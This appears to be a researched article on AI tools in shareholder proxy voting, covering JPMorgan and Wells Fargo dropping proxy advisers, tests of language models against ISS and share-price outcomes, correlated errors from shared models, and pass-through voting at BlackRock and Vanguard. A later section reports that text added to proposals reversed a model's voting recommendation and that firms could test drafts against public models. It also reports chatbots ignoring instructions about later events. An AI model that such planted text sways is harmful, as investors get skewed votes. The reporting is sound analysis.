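The guidelines leave decisions to people, and their description of the voting process does not mention AI or Proxy IQ. Some rules determine the vote in advance. If portfolio managers or stewardship staff want to depart from one of these rules, an employee called the proxy administrator reviews their reasons and can refer the question to a committee. For case-by-case votes, which include executive pay, mergers and contested board elections, the administrator either decides based on past experience or passes the vote to portfolio managers, who may vote differently from one another on their own clients' shares.

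In its memo, quoted by IPE, JPMorgan promised to extend the independent analysis that staff "have always applied to every vote". That analysis probably doesn't go very deep on most items. In 2025 the firm voted on 100,672 proposals with a stewardship team of 31, or about 3,200 proposals per person. More than 1,000 investment professionals share the work, but their main job is choosing investments.

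Reports also differ on how much money is involved. *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* (Torrenzano, 2026) puts the total at more than $7 trillion, ESG Today at over $4.5 trillion, and Paul, Weiss at about $4 trillion. The totals differ mainly because they count different things, as JPMorgan's own figures show.

| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $7.3 trillion | All client assets of the asset and wealth management division, including assets it does not manage |
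| $4.9 trillion | Assets the division manages |
| $4.3 trillion | Assets that J.P. Morgan Asset Management manages |
| $1.28 trillion | The equities within the $4.3 trillion, worldwide |
| Over $3 trillion | Portfolios on Spectrum, the investment platform that hosts Proxy IQ, at the end of 2024 |

All the figures except the last are for the end of 2025. The equities figure comes closest to measuring the value of the US shares that JPMorgan votes with Proxy IQ's help, but it includes shares in foreign companies and may leave out shares in mixed portfolios.

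### Wells Fargo and the wider market

Three weeks after JPMorgan's move became public, Wells Fargo's wealth and investment management division launched its own voting system. Wells Fargo (2026) said the system follows the firm's custom policy and that Broadridge helps administer it. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the division also cut ties with ISS.

The division has $2.5 trillion in client assets, according to ESG Today's *Wells Fargo Launches In-House Voting System to Cut Reliance on Proxy Advisors*, but the service covers only assets over which Wells Fargo has both investment and voting authority. Romanek's *Second Institutional Investor Stops Using Proxy Advisors* notes that the service excludes the Wells Fargo mutual funds, which Allspring Global Investments manages and votes. A custom policy on a Broadridge platform doesn't require AI, and Glass Lewis's clients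 had similar arrangements a decade ago. Wells Fargo's move is therefore better evidence that managers are taking votes in-house than that they are adopting AI.

Managers that don't build a tool can buy one. Tumelo, a voting-technology company, launched an AI research platform called ProxyBeacon in early 2026, and Glass Lewis's merger with Clarity AI also suggests that managers will be able to buy AI tools. The Daily Upside reports that Bryan McGannon of US SIF, a sustainable-investment group, expects more managers to leave proxy advisers, particularly big managers that can afford to invest in AI. Glass Lewis (2026) surveyed stewardship teams and found that cost is the barrier to adopting technology and integration is the barrier to using it more widely. Brian Daly, the SEC official whose speech criticised proxy advisers, called AI a "compelling opportunity" for voting.

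These changes had little visible effect on the 2026 season. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) suggests that the gap in votes between items ISS supported and items it opposed was as wide as before. Maister and Sparling report in *2026 Say-on-Pay Results* that support averaged 56.9% at widely held companies whose pay plans ISS opposed. That was lower than in any pre-pandemic year they reviewed, though much of the weakness was at companies with large one-time awards, which investors may have disliked regardless of ISS's advice. *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Marchis-Mouren and Lapore, 2026), however, describes voting influence as more fragmented.

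Season totals record how many shares were voted each way but not how each investor reached its decision, so they can't show how well the AI tools worked. A single manager's change of method would also be hard to see in an average across thousands of shareholders.

### From a filing to a recorded vote

In *AI and the Future of Proxy Research*, Tumelo co-founder Goodwin explains how ProxyBeacon works. Goodwin has a product to sell but is frank about what remains difficult. JPMorgan's system may be built differently, but any such tool has to use a company's documents to decide how to vote.

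Suppose the nurse's fund is voting on the carmaker's executive pay, using two rules loosely based on JPMorgan's guidelines:

1. Vote against if the chief executive's target pay rose and the company's five-year shareholder return was more than 20 percentage points below the median of its peers.
2. If last year's pay vote received 60% support or less, vote against unless the board has engaged with shareholders and addressed their concerns.

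Target pay is what the chief executive would receive for meeting the board's goals. At the carmaker it rose from $15 million to $18 million, including a $4 million special award. The five-year return was 12%, against a peer median of 40%, and last year's pay plan received 58% support.

The software begins by collecting the proxy statement, which sets out the ballot items and executive pay. ProxyBeacon makes SEC filings available for research within an hour of publication. Ten days before the meeting, the carmaker files a supplement announcing that the board has withdrawn the special award, which reduces target pay from $18 million to $14 million. If the software analysed the documents only when the proxy statement came out, its recommendation is still based on the higher figure. Goodwin counts late filings like this among the hard cases.

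The software then searches the filings for passages relevant to each rule. It has already converted the filings, including tables and charts, into text that it can search by meaning as well as by exact words. It gives the closest matches to a language model, which must answer from those passages alone and cite them. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, works well when the answer is in one place. But a comparison of pay over several years may need passages from several filings, and the search can miss one or bury it in irrelevant text. To prevent this, ProxyBeacon classifies each question, plans the search, and ranks and filters the results. If it finds no answer in the documents, it is supposed to report that no source is available.

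Next, the model extracts the figures. Proxy statements contain several measures of pay, and one of them, "compensation actually paid", moves with the share price. At the carmaker it fell from $17 million to $11 million. If the model extracts this figure as target pay, its output will show a pay cut and cite a genuine table in the filing.

Small error rates add up when a vote depends on many facts. Tumelo reports 99.2% accuracy for ProxyBeacon. If each vote needed ten answers and errors were independent, about 8% of votes would rest on at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.992¹⁰).

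The software uses whatever figures it has to apply the house policy. It can apply the first rule by arithmetic. The second rule requires someone to judge whether the board has really addressed shareholders' concerns, so in this example, unless the first rule has already decided the vote, the software refers it to staff.

| Source of the pay figures | Change in pay | First rule | Draft recommendation |
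|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy statement, correct table | $15m to $18m | Applies | Against |
| Proxy statement, wrong table | $17m to $11m | Does not apply | Refer to staff |
| Proxy statement and supplement | $15m to $14m | Does not apply | Refer to staff |

The wrong table and the up-to-date documents lead to the same recommendation, so nobody could find the error by checking recommendations alone. The policy can also fail when every figure is correct. If the fund used peers chosen by the carmaker and their median return was 30%, the gap would be only 18 points and the first rule would not apply even at $18 million.

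The model now drafts a reason to go with the recommendation. If it uses the wrong table, it might write a clear, well-sourced explanation that pay fell by 35% and is more in line with performance, even though no such fall occurred.

A referral gives a member of the stewardship team a chance to catch the mistake. Someone who opens the supplement will see that the board met large shareholders and withdrew the award, and may reasonably vote for the plan. But in the busiest weeks of the season, a reviewer who has found the last fifty drafts correct may approve the next one without opening the documents. If the software missed the supplement, it recommends a vote against the plan without referring the case, so a reviewer may never see it. A fund could guard against this by having staff review every recommendation to vote against management.

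The vote then goes to the voting platform. If the platform has already sent the earlier vote against, someone must replace it before the deadline, or the earlier vote will stand.

Finally, the fund records why it voted that way. JPMorgan's guidelines require the firm to keep documents material to a decision. For an AI-assisted vote, a useful record would include the version of the filing, the rule, the draft and any change the reviewer made. If the record holds only the rule and the final vote, nobody can later tell whether the reviewer opened the supplement. Asking the model afterwards is no substitute, because it can produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the vote.

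### Whether judgement moves into the rules

In *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance*, Sadowsky (2026), who sits on several company boards, argues that AI voting still involves judgment, but that the important choices now lie in the design of the model, its training data, the weight it gives to each factor and the rules for overriding it.

In 2025, JPMorgan's staff weighed two measures of shareholder returns before voting against Citigroup's pay plan. Citigroup's shareholders had earned 2% a year since its chief executive took over in March 2021, against 11% for an index of financial companies. Measured from the end of 2021, they had earned 7.5% a year, close to the sector average. A fixed voting rule would need a single start date, and whoever chose it would largely decide whether Citigroup had underperformed.

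Custom policies had already moved many voting decisions into rules before asset managers used AI, as the Glass Lewis records showed. Language models let software apply more kinds of rules. Older software needed a number, but an asset manager can ask a language model whether a company has "significantly underperformed over the long term", the wording in JPMorgan's guidelines. If nobody defines "significantly", the model's output determines what it means in each vote, so some of the judgement is still made vote by vote, but not by a person. Goodwin warns that different models give different answers to subjective questions and that models change over time, so a fund's votes could change even if its policy didn't. Goodwin advises using AI for measurable rules and leaving subjective ones to staff.

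Sadowsky's claim applies less well to the largest votes. Before Tesla's 2025 meeting, JPMorgan's staff met the company four times about a plan to pay its chief executive up to $1 trillion. They noted that a single instalment could be worth more than $15 billion, while the chief executives of seven other trillion-dollar technology companies earned $239 million on average. A simple rule comparing pay with peers would have led to a vote against the plan, but JPMorgan voted for it after long internal discussion. Goldman Sachs's portfolio managers disagreed about executive pay and split their votes. In both cases people made the judgement about one company at one meeting, though JPMorgan was still developing its AI research at the time.

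Companies may have more trouble correcting a mistake in a routine vote. Sadowsky imagines a system that confuses a board's chair with a namesake from an old scandal, or picks up a blogger's unfounded criticism days before the meeting, with no analyst for the company to call. A tool that uses only company filings would not pick up the blogger's criticism, but it could still misread a pay table. The concern about companies' access to the asset manager is harder to dismiss. JPMorgan had roughly 1,300 conversations with companies in 2025, and 19% of them, or about 250, were in the US, compared with more than 3,000 US annual meetings. Most of the companies holding those meetings therefore had no such conversation with JPMorgan that year, although some may not have wanted one.

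### What managers do not disclose

JPMorgan's stewardship report describes its AI research in a few sentences, which don't name the model, give an error rate or explain when staff must check the output. The firm's voting statistics show how often it opposed management and how often its funds split their votes, but not how many votes a person reviewed. An investor in one of its funds therefore cannot tell from these disclosures whether anyone there read a company's pay plan before the fund voted on it.

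Rob Hardy, a former head of stewardship at JPMorgan's asset-management arm, told IPE that clients should ask which votes are automated, which ones people always review and what triggers a review. They should also ask who is responsible when something goes wrong. Without those answers, outsiders can't tell whether a manager is using AI to study more companies or has switched from automatically following ISS's advice to automatically following its own AI's advice.

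Hardy also fears that AI "could be an excuse to cut costs from stewardship teams". JPMorgan's team grew by seven people in 2025, and the firm expects it to keep growing, which is some evidence against this. But the team grew before the firm gave up outside research in the US, and the incentive to save money on voting is as strong as ever.

Tumelo publishes an accuracy figure of 99.2%, based on its own test questions, with answers that its own staff checked. Goodwin writes that stewardship teams need a system with an "independently verified error rate", which is a higher standard than Tumelo's in-house testing.

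## Tests of AI voting recommendations

Tumelo's accuracy figure measures how well its software finds facts in company documents, but a tool could get every fact right and still recommend poor votes. JPMorgan has published no results for Proxy IQ, but researchers have tested other models on past shareholder votes. They compared the models' recommendations with ISS's advice, share price movements or the results of real contests, none of which is a fully reliable standard.

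### A language model in the role of ISS

In *Beyond Bias*, Lee and Souther (2026) tested whether a language model could do a proxy adviser's job from public documents. They collected 5,185 shareholder proposals that came to a vote at US companies between February 2009 and the end of 2021, and gave each one to Llama 3.3, which Meta released in December 2024. They told the model it was an analyst at a proxy advisory firm, included the sponsor's supporting statement and the board's statement in opposition, and asked it to answer "For" or "Against" without explanation. They turned off randomness in the model's output, so the same prompt always gave the same answer.

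In a second run, they added ISS's guideline for that kind of proposal in that year, with ISS's name removed. They found a matching guideline for 4,566 of the proposals.

Shareholder proposals suit this kind of test because the company's documents set out both sides' arguments. Judging a pay plan or a director requires data from outside those documents, so the results may not apply to those votes.

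The model agreed with ISS on 71.7% of proposals without the guidelines and 75.0% with them. *AI Might Make a Great Proxy Adviser* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), the two researchers' summary of an earlier version of the study, reported about 79%. At one stage the researchers told the model in its prompt that it worked at ISS, which may explain the difference.

ISS supported 74.1% of all the proposals and 80.3% of those with a guideline. Someone who answered "For" every time would therefore have agreed with ISS more often than the model did in either run.

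The rise from 71.7% to 75.0% is also misleading because the two runs cover different proposals. The second run leaves out the 619 proposals without a guideline, on which the model had agreed with ISS only 42.8% of the time. Lee and Souther's counts allow a comparison on the same 4,566 proposals.

| Agreement with ISS | Without guidelines | With guidelines | Always "For" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,566 proposals | 75.6% | 75.0% | 80.3% |
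| The 3,668 that ISS supported | 89.6% | 85.3% | 100% |
| The 898 that ISS opposed | 18.8% | 33.3% | 0% |

The guidelines helped the model identify proposals that ISS would oppose, which is the harder task, but did not raise overall agreement. The average of the last two rows rises from 54% to 59%, while a rule that ignores the documents scores 50%. Even with the guidelines, the model supported two thirds of the proposals that ISS opposed.

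ISS was responsible for some of the disagreement. The share of guidelines applying to these proposals that called for a case-by-case decision rose from about 15% in 2010 to about 45% in 2021. The model agreed with ISS on 62% of the case-by-case proposals in 2021, compared with 80% of those that ISS "generally" supports. In 2011 ISS also opposed 41% of the proposals that, by Lee and Souther's classification, its guidelines required it to support without exception.

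Lee and Souther then tested whether the model's recommendations helped predict the vote. Among proposals that ISS supported, shareholder support averaged 40.2% if the model also supported them and 33.9% if it did not. Much of this gap arose because the model favoured popular kinds of proposal. After the researchers adjusted for the type of proposal, the company, the sponsor and ISS's advice, a "For" from the model was associated with 1.3 percentage points more support, compared with 19.6 points for a "For" from ISS.

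That comparison favors ISS in one respect, because ISS's advice influences votes and no shareholder had seen the model's. The result also held among funds that often depart from ISS's advice, where a "For" from the model was associated with 1.4 points more support. But the effect is small. Lee and Souther write that the model predicts support better than ISS alone, meaning that the two recommendations together predict it slightly better than ISS's does by itself.

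They also looked at environmental and social proposals that had failed. Where the model had supported the proposal, the company had about 1.4 to 2 times as many serious environmental or social incidents over the following year, other things being equal. ISS's advice did not predict these incidents. But this test used only about 300 proposals, and a similar test for governance proposals found no such relationship.

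### The finding on governance consultants

Companies hire governance consultants, including ISS's own subsidiary, partly to get better treatment from proxy advisers. Lee and Souther write that Glass Lewis now offers consulting too. Neither firm names its clients publicly, so the researchers searched companies' proxy statements for references to a governance consultant and found mentions for 507 of the 4,566 proposals.

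Boards oppose nearly all shareholder proposals, so a company benefits when ISS recommends voting against one. If consultants influence ISS, it should oppose proposals that its guidelines favour more often at companies that use consultants than at other companies. Lee and Souther used the model's recommendation to represent the guidelines. The model's recommendation was for the proposal and ISS's was against it on 19.9% of proposals at companies that disclosed a consultant, compared with 12.3% at other companies. The gap was still between 7 and 9 percentage points after they adjusted for differences between companies and years and, in most versions of the analysis, for the type of proposal.

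This finding depends on the model applying the guidelines fairly. The model supported 83% of proposals at companies with consultants and 81% elsewhere, while ISS supported 73% and 81%. ISS therefore seems to have been tougher on equally good proposals at companies with consultants. But a model that supports more than four fifths of all proposals, including most of those ISS opposes, could easily fail to detect a real difference in quality between the two groups.

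A consultant might also have helped the company to fix the problem. Suppose a shareholder proposes that the carmaker's executives keep most of their shares until they retire. Under its guideline, ISS considers whether the company already has strict rules on holding shares. The carmaker adopts such rules on a consultant's advice, and ISS finds them in the company's documents and opposes the proposal. The model is given only the two statements, so it may support the proposal if the board's statement describes the new rules badly. The model and ISS could therefore disagree even though ISS applied its policy correctly.

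Companies with consultants may also fight proposals harder in other ways, and their opposition statements tend to be longer. When Lee and Souther repeated the test with Glass Lewis's guidelines and recommendations, the adjusted gap was less than one point and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The researchers' claims have become more cautious. In 2025 they wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that they had found evidence that consultants influence recommendations. In a later post for ECGI, a corporate governance research institute, they wrote that they were not claiming that "consultants buy favorable ISS recommendations". They now recommend using AI to check proxy advisers rather than replace them. Lee offers an experimental *Pilot Service* that issues recommendations using the study's prompts.

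### A model trained on share prices

Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Proxy Advisor*, tried to predict which voting result would be better for the company's share price. Their system combines three machine-learning methods that look for patterns in numerical data. They used a language model only to sort proposals by topic.

The system learns from past votes. For each one it receives facts about the proposal, such as its topic and sponsor, and about the company, such as its profits, debts and governance ratings. It also receives the abnormal return, which is the share-price movement over the three days around the meeting beyond what general market factors would predict. One set of models learns from proposals that passed and another from proposals that failed. For a new proposal, the system makes both forecasts and recommends:

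"For" if the predicted return after passing > the predicted return after failing; otherwise "Against".

Suppose a shareholder proposes that a carmaker stop letting one person be both chair and chief executive. The system predicts a return of +0.4% if the proposal passes and −0.2% if it fails, so it recommends a vote in favor.

A proposal either passes or fails, so nobody can check both forecasts for a single company. Bakker and colleagues compare many close votes, using the same regression-discontinuity logic that Malenko and Shen applied to ISS's pay screen. Chance largely decides whether a very close proposal passes, and therefore whether the result matches the system's recommendation. If returns are higher when the result matches the recommendation, following the recommendations would have raised share prices on average.

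The researchers built the system on votes up to 2019 and tested it on votes from 2020 to 2024.

| Distance from the majority threshold | Votes | Return when the result matched, minus return when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Within 2.5 points | 181 | 1.51 points |
| Within 3.8 points | 296 | 1.17 points |
| Within 5 points | 388 | 0.97 points |
| Within 7.5 points | 615 | 0.93 points |
| Within 10 points | 816 | 0.76 points |
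| Within 20 points, with adjustments | 2,053 | 0.47 points |

The average gap is about one percentage point, or $100 million for a company worth $10 billion. The design is most convincing for the closest votes, but there are only 181 of them, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 2.7 points. Votes up to 20 points from the threshold differ too much for the chance argument to work well, and the interval for this wider group includes zero. Bakker and colleagues used one-sided tests, which make it easier to find a significant result.

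When they ran the same comparison for ISS and Glass Lewis, returns were no higher when the vote's result matched the adviser's recommendation. They had to estimate the recommendations from investors' voting records, because ISS no longer sells the data to academics and Glass Lewis never has. They also found that sales, profit margins and two other measures grew faster in the year after a vote that matched the system's recommendation, but three others did not.

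One weakness is that the overall figure does not separate the benefit of voting no from any skill in choosing between proposals. The system supported fewer than a quarter of the proposals, so a match usually means that the proposal failed, and a mismatch that it passed. If close proposals generally do more harm than good, opposing every proposal would also produce a gap between matches and mismatches.

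The results also apply only to contentious votes, and investors don't know beforehand which votes will be close. Bakker and colleagues therefore trained another model to predict close votes and repeated the test on the votes predicted to be close. The gap was still positive.

Investors also care about things other than share prices. Bakker and colleagues offer their recommendations as a benchmark for what it costs to pursue other goals, not as instructions on how to vote.

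### Chatbots and proxy fights

Individual investors and small firms are more likely to ask an ordinary chatbot how to vote than to build their own system. *AI as the New Proxy Advisor* (Estin, Capuano and Fallati, 2026) tested four chatbots on 49 contests from 2023 to 2025 in which an activist investor either proposed its own board candidates or campaigned against a transaction. On three days in winter 2026, each chatbot received the same prompt, which asked it to recommend whether investors should back management, the activist or some of each side.

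| | Activist | Split | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 51% | 12% | 37% |
| Claude | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| Gemini | 35% | 42% | 23% |
| Perplexity | 52% | 7% | 41% |
| Chatbots combined | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| ISS | 36% | 8% | 56% |
| Glass Lewis | 42% | 3% | 55% |
| Actual results | 14% | 27% | 59% |

The combined row uses the study's own figures, not a simple average of the four chatbots. By this measure, the chatbots backed companies much less often than either proxy adviser, and less often than shareholders did. That doesn't show that the chatbots were wrong, since the side that wins a vote isn't necessarily right.

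The contrast with the advisers is also less clear than it looks in the table. The study's chart gives two sets of figures for each adviser, one for the selected contests and one for a three-year average. In one of the four sets, an adviser backed the activist 64% of the time, compared with 45% for the chatbots. Whether chatbots favour activists more than proxy advisers do therefore depends on the adviser and the contests chosen.

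Estin and both coauthors work for Kekst CNC, which sells communications advice to companies in such fights. They conclude that companies and activists should adapt their communications to AI, and the firm could sell them help with doing so. Five Blocks, which supplied the study's data systems, sells a service that monitors what AI models write about companies.

The chatbots also had no voting policy to follow. Meredith Ervine of TheCorporateCounsel.net suggests the results are therefore most relevant to individual investors who ask a chatbot how to vote. The results might differ for a model given one investor's preferences, as in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025).

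The chatbots also drew on the proxy advisers they might replace, citing their support in 71% of recommendations in favor of companies and 58% of those in favor of activists. An investor who replaces a proxy adviser such as ISS with a chatbot may still get the adviser's opinion second-hand.

### Knowledge of past outcomes

All tests on past votes risk lookahead bias, which occurs when a model uses information from after the date on which it is supposed to be deciding. Meta released Llama 3.3 three years after the last vote in Lee and Souther's sample, so its training data could have included news of the results.

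Lee and Souther told the model to use only information from before the date of the proxy statement. They also repeated the test with the names of all organisations removed from the statements. Agreement with ISS was then 73.3% without the guidelines and 76.1% with them, slightly higher than before. If the model had been remembering individual companies' votes, agreement should have fallen. ISS also keeps most of its recommendations behind a paywall, so the model probably saw few of them in training.

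Removing company names does not remove general hindsight, because a model trained on later text may still use information about which kinds of proposal became popular. The study's published abstract attributes the agreement to "AI's rule application rather than lookahead bias". The names test is better evidence against lookahead bias than for rule application, because adding the rules did not raise agreement on the same proposals.

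Telling a model to ignore later events does not reliably work. The chatbots in the Kekst CNC test had a similar instruction but did not always follow it, and sometimes wrote that the result had proved them right. Companies won most of those contests outright, though, so knowing the results should have made the chatbots more favourable to companies, not to activists.

Bakker and colleagues protect best against test votes appearing in the training data, because they trained their forecasting models only on votes from before each test year. For language models, the best test would be to record their recommendations before the meetings take place.

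### Agreement with ISS as a standard

Lee and Souther treat agreement with ISS as evidence that the model works and disagreement as possible evidence that ISS is biased. Both readings are reasonable, but the data cannot show how much of the 25% disagreement comes from the model's mistakes and how much comes from ISS departing from its guidelines. Lee and Souther use shareholder votes as an independent check, but ISS's advice also influences those votes.

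ISS's advice also changes. Carlock, Filosa and colleagues report in *Staying Alive* that ISS opposed management less often in some categories in 2026. A model that copied ISS's earlier recommendations could therefore match its later ones less often without having become any worse.

A newer model with a carefully written prompt can closely match ISS's recommendations. In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, a political scientist gave a Claude model instructions based on ISS's principles and got it to agree with ISS on more than 90% of 35 shareholder proposals. The sample is small, and the result may overstate how often the model would agree with ISS on other proposals if the political scientist adjusted the prompt using the same 35. If Bakker and colleagues are right that following ISS does not raise share prices, copying its recommendations perfectly would not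 help investors who care only about returns.

An asset manager needs to know whether the tool follows the manager's own policy. The manager could have experienced staff apply the policy to a sample of proposals without seeing the tool's answers, then compare their answers with the tool's. The manager should also measure how often staff agree with one another, because a tool can hardly be expected to match staff who disagree about the same documents.

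### Sensitivity to wording

Lee and Souther tried other versions of their prompt. In one, they told the model to follow the guidelines strictly, and in another, they told it that it was a fund manager with a duty to clients. The model supported 3,898 proposals under the first prompt and 3,500 under the second, so at least 398 recommendations, or about 9%, must have changed. The real number could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in these totals. Agreement with ISS changed less, from 76.4% under the first prompt to 72.2% under the second.

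The choice of model mattered much more. Without guidelines, Llama supported 87% of the proposals, while Qwen3, a newer model from Alibaba, supported 8%. With ISS's guidelines, the figures were 82% and 66%. This smaller gap suggests that the Kekst CNC results might have been quite different if the chatbots had been given a written policy.

In 38% of the Kekst CNC contests, a chatbot changed its recommendation at least once when given the same prompt again. Lee and Souther avoided this by switching off the random element in the model's output, but a model that answers consistently can still repeat the same mistake.

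### Text written to sway models

Companies and activists write much of the material that AI voting tools use. Press releases, including copies on automated websites, made up nearly a third of the sources that the chatbots cited in the Kekst CNC test, compared with 10% for regulatory filings and 6% for leading business publications. Estin and colleagues suggest studying whether companies and activists should "flood the zone" with more press releases during a contest. A tool limited to regulatory filings would still rely on material that companies write.

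The political scientist at Free Systems found that adding text to a proposal, including claims about which investors supported it, could reverse a model's recommendation even when the request to the company stayed the same. The model with instructions based on ISS's principles was harder to manipulate than one without them, but it still changed its recommendation on one proposal. Some of the additions would look out of place in a real filing, so the tests show that manipulation is possible but don't measure how often it would work in practice.

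Lee and Souther's data contain a milder sign of the same problem. Among proposals of the same type, doubling the length of the sponsor's text was associated with an increase of 9 percentage points in the chance that the model would support the proposal, and 6 points for ISS. Doubling the length of the board's reply was associated with a 2-point decrease for the model and almost no change for ISS. Longer texts may contain better arguments, so this doesn't prove that length itself affects the model's recommendations.

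Companies have long tailored their documents to ISS's policies. With a public AI model, a company can also test hundreds of drafts in private, which it can't do with ISS's analysts, and file the one that gets the best response. The advantage would be greatest if most investors used the same few models.

### Many managers, one mistake

Shared models also create a risk even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. Estin and colleagues expect many smaller investors to use widely available chatbots and larger firms to build their tools on a few major models. If one of these models misreads a filing, many managers could make the same mistake at the same meeting.

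Suppose 100 votes are cast on a proposal at the carmaker. Ten asset managers have 4 votes each, and under their policies, all ten should vote against it. The other shareholders cast 36 votes for and 24 against. If every manager follows its policy, the proposal fails by 64 to 36. It needs more than 50 votes to pass, so at least four managers would have to vote for it by mistake (36 + 4 × 4 = 52).

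Each of the ten managers' tools has a 10% chance of making a particular mistake. The chance that four or more managers make it is 1.3% if the errors are independent, but 10% if all ten use one model and make the mistake together.

| Arrangement | Average number of wrong votes | Chance that the proposal wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent tools | 4 | 1.3% |
| Six managers share a model, four have independent tools | 4 | 10.0% |
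| All ten share a model | 4 | 10.0% |

The tools are equally accurate in every row, and the average number of wrong votes is the same. But when the managers share a model, the wrong result is almost eight times as likely. Only six of the ten need to share it, because six managers have enough votes to change the result. An accuracy figure for a single tool, such as Tumelo's, can't measure this risk.

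Real errors would fall between these extremes. Managers with different policies, prompts and documents would not always make the same mistake, even if they used the same model. Most votes are also too lopsided for a shared error to change the result, but a large enough group of managers could reverse a wide margin, as in the example.

Managers that automatically follow ISS's benchmark already share its mistakes, so AI would not be replacing a system of ten independent tools. Moving these managers to several different models could make their errors less alike. Errors would become more alike if managers that now make their own decisions moved to one popular model.

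## Pass-through voting at large asset managers

Pass-through voting lets a fund's investors direct the votes on their portion of its shares, usually by picking a policy from a short menu. Proxy advisers and AI tools, by contrast, can change how an asset manager reaches a decision, but the manager still casts the vote. BlackRock introduced pass-through voting for some institutional clients in January 2022, and Vanguard and State Street opened programmes to individual investors in 2023.

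Political pressure was a major reason the three managers introduced pass-through voting, according to Brav, Li and colleagues (2026) in *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution*. Republicans objected to the managers' growing support for environmental and social proposals. In 2021 Texas barred government bodies from doing business with managers that boycotted oil and gas companies. In 2022 a group of conservative senators proposed the INDEX Act, which would have required managers of index funds to follow their investors' voting instructions. Dorothy Lund, one of the study's four researchers, had made a similar suggestion in 2018, but her concern was that index fund managers had too little incentive to vote well. The researchers warn that managers may be giving up votes to avoid government attention, whether or not their investors benefit.

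### From a menu choice to a split ballot

Suppose the nurse also has $50,000 in her index fund through her own brokerage account. If the fund were one of Vanguard's, she would log in and choose one of five voting policies. Vanguard's *Investor Choice* says she could switch policies at any time, and that her choice would apply automatically to other Vanguard funds in her account as they joined the programme. If her account were with another broker, she could enrol through Broadridge's ProxyVote website, provided Broadridge had access to her ownership records.

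An investor who chooses a voting policy through her fund does not see the ballots of the companies it holds. The fund works out her portion of each company's shares and applies her policy to them. Suppose she has $50,000 in a $50 billion fund, or a millionth of it. The fund holds 3.2 million shares in a carmaker but has lent out 200,000, which it cannot vote. Her portion is a millionth of the remaining 3 million, or three votes. The fund adds up the portions of everyone who chose the same policy, so its ballot can contain votes on both sides of the same question.

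In May 2026, ExxonMobil asked shareholders to approve moving its legal home from New Jersey to Texas. Vanguard's *ExxonMobil redomiciliation* (2026) lists the vote under each voting policy.

| Policy | What it follows | Vote on the move |
|---|---|---|
| Company Board-Aligned | The board's recommendation on every item | For |
| Egan-Jones Wealth-Focused | Egan-Jones's advice, which rejects environmental and social proposals unless they contribute directly to revenue | For |
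| Glass Lewis ESG | Glass Lewis's advice, which favours more disclosure on environmental, social and governance matters | Against |
| Mirror Voting | The proportions in which other shareholders vote | Split |
| Fund Proxy Policy (the default) | The policy adopted by the fund's trustees | For |

Egan-Jones accepted the company's statement that it was not adopting any Texas provisions that would weaken shareholders' rights. But Glass Lewis concluded under its ESG policy that the new bylaws effectively took away shareholders' right to act by written consent, without a meeting. An investor could hardly have predicted that disagreement from the short descriptions on the policy menu. Vanguard warns that only the board-aligned and mirror policies are mechanical, and that the other three depend on the judgement of whoever applies them.

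### The three programmes compared

BlackRock and Vanguard now offer voting choice on similar amounts of money, but take-up is much higher at BlackRock. The figures below are as of 30 June 2026 for BlackRock and 31 July 2026 for Vanguard (2026).

| | BlackRock Voting Choice | Vanguard Investor Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Who can choose | Mostly institutions, plus US individuals in eligible funds | Individuals, financial advisers and retirement plan sponsors in 32 index funds |
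| Eligible assets | $3.96 trillion | About $4 trillion |
| Assets taking part | $923 billion (23%) | $151 billion (4%) |
| Menu | 16 policies from ISS, Glass Lewis and Egan-Jones | The five policies above |
| Default | BlackRock's stewardship team | The fund's own policy |

The type of client probably explains most of the difference in take-up. A pension fund has staff who can compare policies, and a single decision there can cover billions of dollars. BlackRock also gives institutions more options than it gives individuals. Some institutions can apply their own policy to their part of a pooled fund, and clients with separate accounts can decide particular votes themselves. BlackRock first included individuals in a 2024 pilot in its S&P 500 fund, which offered six third-party policies.

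State Street's programme has the same basic design, as Brav and colleagues describe it. Institutions and individuals can opt in to policies written by proxy advisers, and State Street's stewardship team votes for everyone else. The programme offers more policies than Vanguard's but fewer than BlackRock's, and clients have enrolled fewer assets in it than in BlackRock's.

These menus give proxy advisers a new role. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo have stopped using the advisers' recommendations, but BlackRock's clients can write their own policy, leave the vote with BlackRock, or choose from sixteen policies, all from proxy advisers. Glass Lewis plans to retire one of the sixteen, its benchmark policy, in 2027.

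### Who takes part at Vanguard

Vanguard's *How Investors Vote* report, published in September 2026, counted 507,000 participating investors, up from 82,000 a year earlier. Their assets rose from $9 billion to $151 billion.

The assets taking part in Vanguard's voting programme have grown mostly because Vanguard opened it to more assets. In the first half of 2025, the programme covered eight funds worth about $264 billion, and roughly 3% of those assets took part. A year later, it covered $4 trillion, and just under 4% took part. About 2% of the 22 million eligible investors have chosen a voting policy. Investors have also made choices for another $120 billion in funds due to join in 2027. Vanguard expects that expansion to double eligible assets to $8 trillion (Segal, 2026, *Vanguard Finds Younger Investors Choose ESG Voting Policy at Twice the Rate*), so these early choices would cover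 about 3% of the assets being added.

The next table shows what participants chose, weighted by assets. Some columns don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Policy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company Board-Aligned | 17% | 30% | 24% | 38% |
| Egan-Jones Wealth-Focused | not offered | not offered | 23% | 22% |
| Glass Lewis ESG | 45% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Fund Proxy Policy | 36% | 43% | 35% | 28% |
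| Not voting (2023–24) or mirror voting (2025–26) | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

The ESG policy's share fell from 45% to 12%. Vanguard attributes the latest drop mainly to the new funds, which brought in different investors, so it may not mean that existing investors changed their minds. In Vanguard's ESG U.S. Stock ETF, which has been in the programme from the start, the policy's share rose from 73% to 78%.

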